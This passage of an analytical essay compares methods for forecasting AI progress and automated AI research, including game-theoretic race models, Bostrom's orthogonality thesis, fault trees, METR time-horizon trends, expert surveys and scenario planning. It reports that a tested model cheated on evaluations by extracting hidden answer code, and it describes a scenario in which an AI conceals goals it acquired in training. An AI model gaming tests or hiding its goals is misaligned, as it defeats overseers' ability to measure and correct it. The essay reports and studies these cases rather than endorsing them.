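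Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and powerful new weapons that might result from AGI. Each makes the rivalry worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps cooperation because a player who cheats can expect punishment in the next round. But a breakthrough that settled the contest would weaken that threat, since there might be no next round.

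Finally, Root adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues goals nobody intended. These could make cooperation possible. The table illustrates how, using invented payoffs rather than his. "Racing" includes sabotage, and each number is the payoff to one country.

| What the country and its rival do | No shared risk | A second racer adds little danger | A second racer adds much danger |
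|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Equilibrium | Both race | Both hold back, or both race | Both hold back |

In the middle column, each country's best response is to do what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. In the last column, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because joining the race would add too much danger.

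The important assumption is therefore how much a country reduces the danger by staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe caused by a rival, so in its model the severity of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy AGI. Both papers use sound game theory, but they differ on a fact that engineers would have to establish.

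Root also treats each country as a single player. A political scientist would want to vary that assumption, since companies, armies and legislatures within a country often want different things. An economist would question the payoffs. If automated research turned a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, the reward for racing alone might be 8 instead of 4, and the shared danger would have to be much greater for holding back to make sense.

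### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we can't rely on very intelligent machines to behave well, which would make a race matter more. His orthogonality thesis, as Avin summarises it, is that arbitrarily high intelligence is compatible with a wide range of ultimate goals, including ones that would seem foolish to us.

The argument starts with Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system with this skill can work out which actions would produce the most paperclips or cure the most disease. Getting better at such reasoning improves its plans but gives it no reason to change its goal. So a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

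Some philosophers object that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom can reply that a machine might lack full rationality in this sense and still be extremely good at achieving its goals, which is enough to make it dangerous. The reply works, but it shows how much his argument depends on his definition of intelligence.

The thesis is about what is possible, and it gives no probability that a real AI system would have a harmful goal. Bostrom treats the origin of the goals as fixed, but a machine-learning researcher would vary it, because developers train their systems on human writing and human feedback instead of picking goals at random. This training may make good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For automated AI research, the thesis implies that we can't assume a system that is better at designing its successor will also be better at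 choosing the successor's goals.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Risk analysts try to assign probabilities to such possibilities. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe* (2017) uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers also use to study accidents in complex systems. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works down to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one event would be enough, the analyst subtracts the probability that none happens from 1.

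In a simplified tree with invented numbers, a catastrophe requires that AI research becomes self-sustaining (40%), that the resulting system has dangerous goals (30%), and that containment fails. Containment can fail through human error (30%) or a technical flaw (30%), so its probability of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.51, or about 6%.

This multiplication is valid only if the events are independent or if each probability already takes the earlier events into account. Suppose rapid self-improvement happens mainly when companies are in a hurry, and hurried companies make more mistakes. If the chance of dangerous goals is then 60% and the chance of failed containment 80%, the result is 19%, three times as high. A game theorist would expect this connection, since a race affects every branch of the tree.

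Analysts must also define each event carefully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that greater use of AI in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. An analyst who raised the 40% because AI wrote most of a company's code might be measuring the wrong thing. The tree is still useful for comparing precautions. Halving the chance of human error, for example, reduces the risk in the independent case from about 6% to 5%, while halving the chance of dangerous goals reduces it to 3%.

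### Do such studies predict badly?

Avin rates single-discipline studies as strong on argument and weak on prediction. He blames the weak predictions on biases, partial perspectives, hidden feedback and the difficulty of calibration.

The cases here support his explanation better than his verdict. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out a feedback loop, but it covers the ten years to 2034, so nobody can yet say it was wrong. Bostrom's thesis and Barrett and Baum's tree contain no dated predictions to check. Sarma and colleagues also find that the field's influential models lack independent validation, so it is hard to show whether they predict well or badly.

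A common defence of models is that they are meant to show which assumption matters, and the growth models do this well. They reduce a vague dispute about intelligence explosions to how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort, which companies could measure. This also helps planners choose better warning signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, but in Cunningham and colleagues' model even full automation need not produce an acceleration. A rise in the research gain from each new AI model would be a better trigger.

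But the defence has a limit, because varying a model's inputs can only test the assumptions its author included. Someone who adjusted Acemoglu's four percentages could learn that the share of profitable tasks matters a great deal, but not that research matters more, because none of the percentages represents research.

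## What do trend lines and expert surveys say about timing?

An economist's model can go wrong because its author left out a mechanism. Trend lines and surveys avoid this problem because they don't specify a mechanism. Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will keep driving it at the same rate, while survey respondents can reason however they like. Both methods produce dates, which planners want, but the dates range from January 2027 to 2098.

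### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, which produces it as follows.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people as they do them.
2. It runs each AI system on the same tasks and records the successes and failures.
3. It fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length at which the chance is 50%, which is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is much shorter.
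5. It plots the horizons against the systems' release dates and calculates how long they take to double.

On METR's time horizon plot, a horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The system may finish them much faster. People often misread the 12 hours as the system's own working time, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review.

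The best horizon in February 2026 was about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, would take a roughly 14-fold increase, or about 3.8 doublings. When that happens depends on the doubling time, and METR has published different figures for different periods.

| Period of the data | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 340 days | January 2027 |
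| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 500 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 750 days | February 2028 |

The longest series combines results from two sets of tasks, because METR (2026) did not retest models from before 2023 on its newer set, Time Horizon 1.1, and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time in the combined series is 196 days, the same as on the old tasks alone.

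In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The calculation uses a 12-hour figure from after the correction and doubling times from before it. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, so this mismatch should move the dates by weeks at most.

The choice of success rate matters much more. In April 2026 the best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, an eighth of the 12-hour horizon, so it needs three more doublings than the 12-hour horizon does to reach a working month. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the extra doublings add between nine and nineteen months.

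A bigger difficulty is that METR's tasks are too short to test any of these predictions. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems fail too few tasks to be measured. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and 167 hours is about ten times that. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also has gaps because METR lacks the capacity to test every release.

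Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve what METR published about the test.

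In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results from METR's tests. According to Newsroom America, METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did much worse on tasks that depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. This matters for automated research, which requires deciding what is worth testing.

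### What the trend line leaves out

Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes continuity and so can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Trends are still worth considering, and they note that similar methods did reasonably well for computer chips. But AI's recent progress has depended on inputs that may not keep growing. The computing power used to train leading models has risen four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models may also use up the supply of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. METR's chart wouldn't show either limit until progress slowed.

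Progress could instead run ahead of the trend line if AI speeds up AI research. METR's staff examined whether this had begun at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

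This is the most direct evidence so far on what happens as AI takes over research, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Even if the estimate is right, one doubling of the pace doesn't show that the pace will double again. In the growth models, that depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough to research effort. METR's staff saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but they had little confidence in that conclusion.

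The trend line also doesn't show how performance on tests differs from performance on a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, the 50% horizon for real research in October 2026 was probably about three hours at most. METR's tests had given a horizon of 12 hours eight months earlier. Starting from three hours, the horizon would have to double 5.8 times to reach a working month. At METR's doubling times, that would happen between early 2028 and late 2029.

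In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing every month. He seems to be right about the gap, but his claim that it is growing depends on his choice of an 80% success rate. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At the lower success rates they achieved on these tasks, the length of task more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Agents appear to be improving at long tasks, most of which they still fail, faster than they are becoming reliable.

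Results also vary with the type of work. OpenAI puts the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single time horizon can't describe both.

### Four rounds of asking researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers about high-level machine intelligence in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimate how likely the technology is by certain years, and others estimate when its probability will reach certain levels. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

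In the 2016 round, that year was 2061. The table shows the later rounds, with the equivalent dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation.

| Survey round | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024, published in September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

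Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, a negligible difference. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Most of the drop came between summer 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six between those rounds, so they sampled slightly different populations.

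The date survey respondents gave for full automation moved by 66 years in about two and a half years. Nobody learned enough in that time to justify such a change, so respondents probably have no settled view about the next century.

Some respondents also think the technology could arrive earlier than the headline dates of 2047 and 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. A government that prepares for one-in-ten risks would care more about these earlier years.

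### How the wording moves the date

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests the gap between answers to the two questions could arise because respondents expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. Sarma and colleagues similarly treat full automation as requiring both capability and economic deployment. But AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become automatable, not when machines would take them over. If professional reviewers read the question as one about deployment, some respondents probably did too.

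Sarma and colleagues report that even framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the well-known change between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. That change is still meaningful, because AI Impacts kept almost all its questions identical from round to round. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of them in a 2019 follow-up survey, so its results don't belong in the series.

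Keeping the wording constant doesn't correct for who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 round replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. These researchers know most about unreleased models, but they may also be unusually optimistic about their employers' prospects, so including more of them might not make the result more accurate.

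### A panel and a prediction platform

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

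Quoting these dates without the condition makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. The panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. Multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate, but the unconditional median date must be later than 2050. We also can't conclude that this panel is more cautious than AI Impacts' respondents. Its definition of AGI is easier to meet because it excludes physical work, but it also requires machines to outperform very good professionals.

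The panel's short-term forecasts were cautious too. The median expert forecast a 3.4-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, slightly slower than METR's long-run trend. The recent trend of 89 days per doubling would bring the horizon to about ten hours, so the experts evidently did not just extend it.

Such medians also don't show how deeply experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that in the panel's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

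Forecasts on Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' predictions, have shifted much more than survey results. The platform's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Users can change their forecasts whenever a new model appears, while survey respondents must wait for the next round. Sarma and colleagues think the narrow criteria Metaculus needs to score forecasts probably make its dates earlier than those from surveys.

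### Expectations about automated research

Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive don't cover what would follow if AI systems did most AI research. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from leading companies and universities about this for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers broadly agreed about the early stages, expecting AI to improve at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, as assistants gradually became autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which is what a government would most want to know.

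Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, trend lines based on public models will lag behind these systems. In an example reported by Infobae, METR's work at Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.9 times on the company's own index of test results, compared with 1.7 in an earlier company document, because METR included unreleased models.

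Interviews can reveal why people disagree, but 25 researchers are too few to show how common each view is. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech. Of these, 26.2% believed that AI could already keep improving itself with little human help, 21.4% expected this within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Almost any of these answers could fit the definition, because respondents could disagree about how much human help is "little".

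AI Impacts has also asked whether technological progress would become ten times faster once machines surpassed people at every task. thezvi thinks it obviously would. The growth models give some reason for doubt, since automated researchers may still have to wait for experiments. Two respondents could agree about AI's abilities and still give opposite answers if one ignored this constraint and the other considered it decisive.

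### How good is the record?

In a 2015 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to say human-level AI was about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. The sample was small and many of the predictions were informal, so the study is more useful as a reason for caution about such forecasts than as a measure of today's forecasters.

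The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit this pattern. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if respondents had always placed the technology the same distance away. But the latest forecast, 18 years ahead, is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious.

Very few recent forecasts have reached their target dates. The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains some that will be easier to score than forecasts of AGI. For example, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website by 2028. The forecasts of a 3.4-hour time horizon have a target date of the end of December 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

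Some specialists have made the same mistake about automated research. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's central estimate was then about 2 times, but the bottom of its range is 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's, so he may yet prove nearly right.

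Other forecasters have expected faster progress than has occurred. In late 2025, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. If Naam is right, the original scenario also greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could handle by now. The limited evidence suggests that panels underestimate progress on tests, while people who extend trends overestimate progress on real work. Both errors could occur at once because tests favour tasks that a computer can check.

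### Does agreement count as confirmation?

In an April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues find that estimated dates for AGI have moved earlier across surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compares the computing power needed for AGI with that of the human brain, gave a median of around 2050. With newer data, similar models give about 2030. Sarma and colleagues treat these methods as independent and argue that their agreement strengthens the evidence. They rate the shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, but specific dates as much less robust.

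The distinction is sensible, but "robust" here refers only to how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict AGI. Almost no forecasts that could test their accuracy have resolved. Even if forecasters have all moved in the same direction, they could still be wrong or not have moved far enough.

The methods are also less independent than they look. Metaculus users shorten their timelines after major model releases, and survey respondents read about the same releases. Models based on computing power use many of the same trends that forecasters study. Sarma and colleagues concede later in the review that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

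A simple formula shows how much this matters. If n methods have the same typical error σ (sigma), and each pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If three methods each have a typical error of ten years and their errors are independent, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error to about 5.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 9.3 years, so the second and third methods add very little. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it would require forecasts whose outcomes are known, which the field lacks.

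Large investments in AI don't solve the problem either. Companies risk their own money, so their expectations deserve some attention, but the biggest spenders often also make the boldest claims about AGI, and they may be spending mainly out of fear that a rival will get there first. Records of AI systems doing real work are a more useful check because they rely on different tasks from METR's. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, but its records put the horizon for research at about a quarter of what METR's tests had shown months earlier. Surveys of people who had all seen METR's chart would probably not have revealed this discrepancy.

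## How do people from several disciplines build scenarios together?

In scenario planning, a group builds a few contrasting futures and tests its decisions against each. An engineer and an economist who disagree about when AI will automate research can still plan together, because the scenarios can include both of their answers. They only have to agree on which uncertainties matter.

Military planners were writing scenarios in the 1950s, according to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 papers. Kahn and Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. The oil company Shell then made the method famous. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), Shell's planners wrote several scenarios in the early 1970s. In some, oil-producing states restricted supply,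 while in another there was no crisis and growth continued. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption.

Shell's example is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds. If a set of scenarios includes both a crisis and no crisis, one of them is almost certain to match what happens, and companies whose scenarios didn't help have little reason to publicize that. Shell's main achievement was to take the unwelcome scenario seriously while there was still time to prepare.

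### Four worlds for 2030

Many planners now build their scenarios from two uncertainties. Suppose a national health service must decide whether to let one foreign company's AI run its patient records and appointments. A group of doctors, economists, engineers and lawyers could build scenarios for this decision as follows.

1. They agree on the decision and the date, in this case 2030.
2. They list the forces that could affect the outcome, such as AI progress, privacy law, public trust, trade disputes and an ageing population.
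3. They rate each force for importance and uncertainty. Ageing is important but fairly predictable, so it goes into every scenario.
4. They pick the two forces that are both most important and most uncertain. Here these are the pace of capability growth and how few companies control the best systems.
5. They combine the extremes of the two forces into four worlds, and write a short account of how each one came about.
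6. They test the contract in each world.
7. They choose signposts, which are measurable changes that would show which world is approaching.

| World in 2030 | Who does AI research | What happens to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, few companies | People, with help from AI | The service works, but the supplier raises its price at renewal |
| Slow progress, many companies | People, with help from AI | The health service pays far more than it would for an equally good rival |
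| Fast progress, few companies | Mostly AI systems, inside two companies | The supplier keeps its best systems for itself and no longer needs the customer |
| Fast progress, many companies | Mostly AI systems, in dozens of organisations | The system is out of date within months, and safety checks can't keep up with its replacements |

The contract has a different problem in each world, but a clause letting the health service move its records to another supplier would help in most of them. Planners hope to find measures like this, which are useful in several futures.

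A good signpost for concentrated control would be the delay before anyone can download a model as good as the best private one. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which Britain's Government Office for Science wrote for policymakers, puts this delay at about three months today. In its scenario with the most concentrated control, the delay is about 18 months.

The table places automated AI research only in the two fast worlds, which may be a mistake. In the growth models, progress can slow down even when AI does all the research, because each discovery is harder than the last. A group that treated automation and speed as the same thing would never write a world in which AI has replaced most researchers but the results are disappointing.

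The two axes also leave out a third force, whether developers can control the systems they build. Fast progress inside two companies could produce either better medicines or machines that nobody can stop, and the table puts both outcomes in the same row. Adding control as a third axis would double the number of worlds to eight, and a fourth axis would make 16. Groups that want to consider more forces therefore need a systematic way to discard combinations.

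### Ruling out combinations

One technique is morphological analysis, in which the group lists the important factors, gives each several possible states, and rules out pairs of states that could not exist together.

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Slow, steady, fast |
| Developers of leading systems | A few, several, many |
| Use of AI at work | Low, medium, high |
| Job losses | Few, some, many |
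| Cooperation between countries | Weak, partial, strong |

Five factors with three states each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations, which is too many to review one by one. But there are only ten pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of states, so the group can check the combinations for consistency by judging 90 pairs of states.

Suppose the group rules out three pairs. Fast progress can't go with many leading developers, because few could afford the computing power. Many job losses can't go with low use of AI or with slow progress. Each rule removes 27 combinations, but 12 combinations break two rules, so 174 remain. A real group would rule out many more pairs, then choose a few contrasting combinations from the rest.

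These judgements can be wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that, according to GO-Science, cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent to train theirs. A group that had ruled out cheap, highly capable systems in 2023 would have had to start again.

Checking factors in pairs can also miss contradictions among three factors. Fast AI progress could go with few job losses if employers hardly used AI. High use could go with few job losses if AI remained weak, and fast progress could go with high use. Pairwise checks would therefore not exclude a scenario with fast progress, high use and few job losses, although the three are much harder to believe together.

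In cross-impact balance, the group scores how strongly each state encourages or discourages every other state, instead of answering yes or no. It then keeps the combinations whose states support one another. The table gives invented scores for two factors with two states each.

| If this is the case | Fast progress | Slow progress | Strong cooperation | Weak cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | | −2 | +2 |
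| Slow progress | | | +1 | −1 |
| Strong cooperation | −1 | +1 | | |
| Weak cooperation | +2 | −2 | | |

The scores reflect a belief that fast progress makes countries suspicious of one another, and that suspicious countries race. Fast progress with weak cooperation is self-consistent because each state favours the other, and the same is true of slow progress with strong cooperation. The other two combinations are inconsistent, because fast progress favours weak cooperation and slow progress favours strong cooperation. With more factors, the group adds up the scores that each state receives from all the others and checks that no alternative state of the same factor would score higher.

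The result can depend on a single belief. GO-Science expects highly capable AI to encourage an arms race but admits that it could also push countries to cooperate. If we reverse the scores in the first row, the arms race scenario drops out and only slow progress with strong cooperation remains. If we also assume that slow progress makes governments lose interest in cooperating, no scenario remains, because fast progress would lead to cooperation, which would slow progress, which would weaken cooperation and so speed progress up again. A group that uses this method should therefore publish its scores along with its scenarios.

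Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that both techniques produce an end state without the events that lead to it. They have built software to generate those events.

### Where the scores come from

A group could agree on its scores through discussion, but senior or talkative members would have too much influence. Delphi rounds reduce this problem because the experts answer anonymously. They would give reasons with their scores, and the rounds would continue until the answers stopped changing much.

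The organisers should look at the spread of answers as well as the average. Suppose six of twelve experts score the effect of fast progress on cooperation at −2 and the other six at +2. The average is zero, which means no effect, but none of them believes that. When they read one another's reasons, they may discover that half were thinking about allies and half about rivals. The organisers can then split the factor in two. If the experts still disagree, the disagreement is a good candidate for an axis, while a force they agree on can go into every scenario.

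Anonymity doesn't remove every social pressure. Some people move towards the middle because they have learned something, others because they don't want to be the odd one out, and the final scores look the same in both cases.

### RAND's eight worlds and GO-Science's five

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) considers who would gain power from AGI, defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. The RAND team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and then revised them into eight. The team chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood.

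| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers its adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Both axes in the health service example were causes, but this table has a cause in its rows and results in its columns, so it doesn't show why a race would favour one side. To explain that, the team lists the assumptions behind a scenario. In the coalition scenario, America and its allies come out ahead only if they keep cooperating to restrict rivals' access to chips, if technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, and if developers can make AGI reliable. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether leadership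 would bring that advantage, since a country close behind might gain as much. An official would probably find this list more useful than the story, because she can check each assumption as events unfold.

The team also considered an outcome in which America and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, but merged it into the first two columns. A reader in Brazil or Nigeria might consider this outcome the most important one.

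GO-Science's scenarios cover more of ordinary life. For its original set in 2023, it gathered over 70 experts and identified five uncertainties. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. Its staff tested every outcome against every other and kept 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition, which GO-Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, adds job displacement as a sixth uncertainty and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. On the security scale, 5 is the safest.

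| Scenario | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation | AI's role in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Speeds it up but doesn't fully automate it |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Speeds it up but doesn't fully automate it |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Does a large share, with diminishing returns |
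| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Does a large share, with diminishing returns |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Sets off rapid self-improvement |

The middle two scenarios are the most useful for our question about AI research. In both, AI systems do a large share of the research, and shortages of computing power and good data keep progress from becoming explosive, but the effects on workers are very different. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more with the staff they have, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely, only half of those replaced find new work, and much of the profit leaves Britain. If GO-Science is right, we can infer little about employment from how much research is automated unless we also know who owns the AI and whether employers use it to replace people.

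GO-Science chose the displacement scores, 2 for one world and 4 for the other, so the difference between them is not a finding. But the comparison does show that automating AI research need not lead to mass unemployment, because it describes a coherent world in which the research is automated and mass unemployment doesn't follow.

Take-Off is less informative because several things go wrong at once. Automated research accelerates, countries race, and the leading AI system conceals goals it acquired in training, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes to the danger. A scenario with equally fast progress but strong cooperation would help to separate their effects, but GO-Science doesn't include one.

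### Crossing AI with society

*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) proposes that researchers write one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society or organisation that receives it, then "inject" each AI scenario into each scenario in the second set.

They use the history of the atomic bomb to argue that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, which someone forecasting only the technology would miss. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, near the end of World War II. If the same physics had been ready in the early 1930s, the bomb would have arrived during a depression, as Hitler rearmed Germany. Nobody can say what would have followed, but the century would have been very different.

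A team applying the method to AI research might combine three technical scenarios (AI takes over most research in 2027, in 2035, or never) with three states of the world (cooperation, rivalry, or war over Taiwan). Of the nine combinations, early automation amid rivalry resembles Take-Off, and early automation amid cooperation is the world GO-Science left out.

The proposal is conceptual, and its main example is modest. Virmajoki and Laakkonen imagine software that finds links between distant research fields, and conclude that it would help universities that want interdisciplinary work but not those that resist it. They also, oddly, list "genealogical modelling" as one of four AI paradigms and illustrate it with an evolutionary biology paper on gene trees.

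The bomb may also be a misleading comparison, because it came out of a secret project and changed world politics within weeks. AI has been affecting investment, jobs and trade policy for years, so it would be hard to write a realistic scenario of society in 2035 without first deciding how AI had changed it. The nine combinations are still worth considering, but some would need so much rewriting that the two original sets would no longer be separate.

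### Who takes part, and what they leave out

Every scenario set depends on who helped make it. Pavel and colleagues warn that they interviewed mostly AI experts, whose technical interests and blind spots may have shaped the results. GO-Science lists 13 departments and government bodies that contributed to its workshops. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, isn't among them, even though job displacement is one of the six uncertainties. None of the 16 outside experts it names comes from a trade union.

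Voting on the scenarios doesn't solve this problem. GO-Science sensibly asked its experts to choose a diverse set, but people who share assumptions also tend to share an idea of what counts as diverse. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning reduces such biases is mixed.

Groups can also agree on something too general to be useful. The main finding of the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't help a minister with a limited budget decide what to prepare for first.

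A narrower scope can produce more precise warnings. In February 2017, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired a workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and states might misuse AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), had 26 authors and covered about the next five years. It warned that AI could automate the laborious parts of hacking and targeted fraud, and that chatbots might win a victim's trust through long conversations. It also included a scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry.

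The warning about labour was good, though early. GO-Science cites a Chinese espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. No known case resembles the killer cleaning robot. The report deliberately excluded harm that AI systems might cause without a malicious user, so it could not have prepared anyone for the concealed goals in Take-Off.

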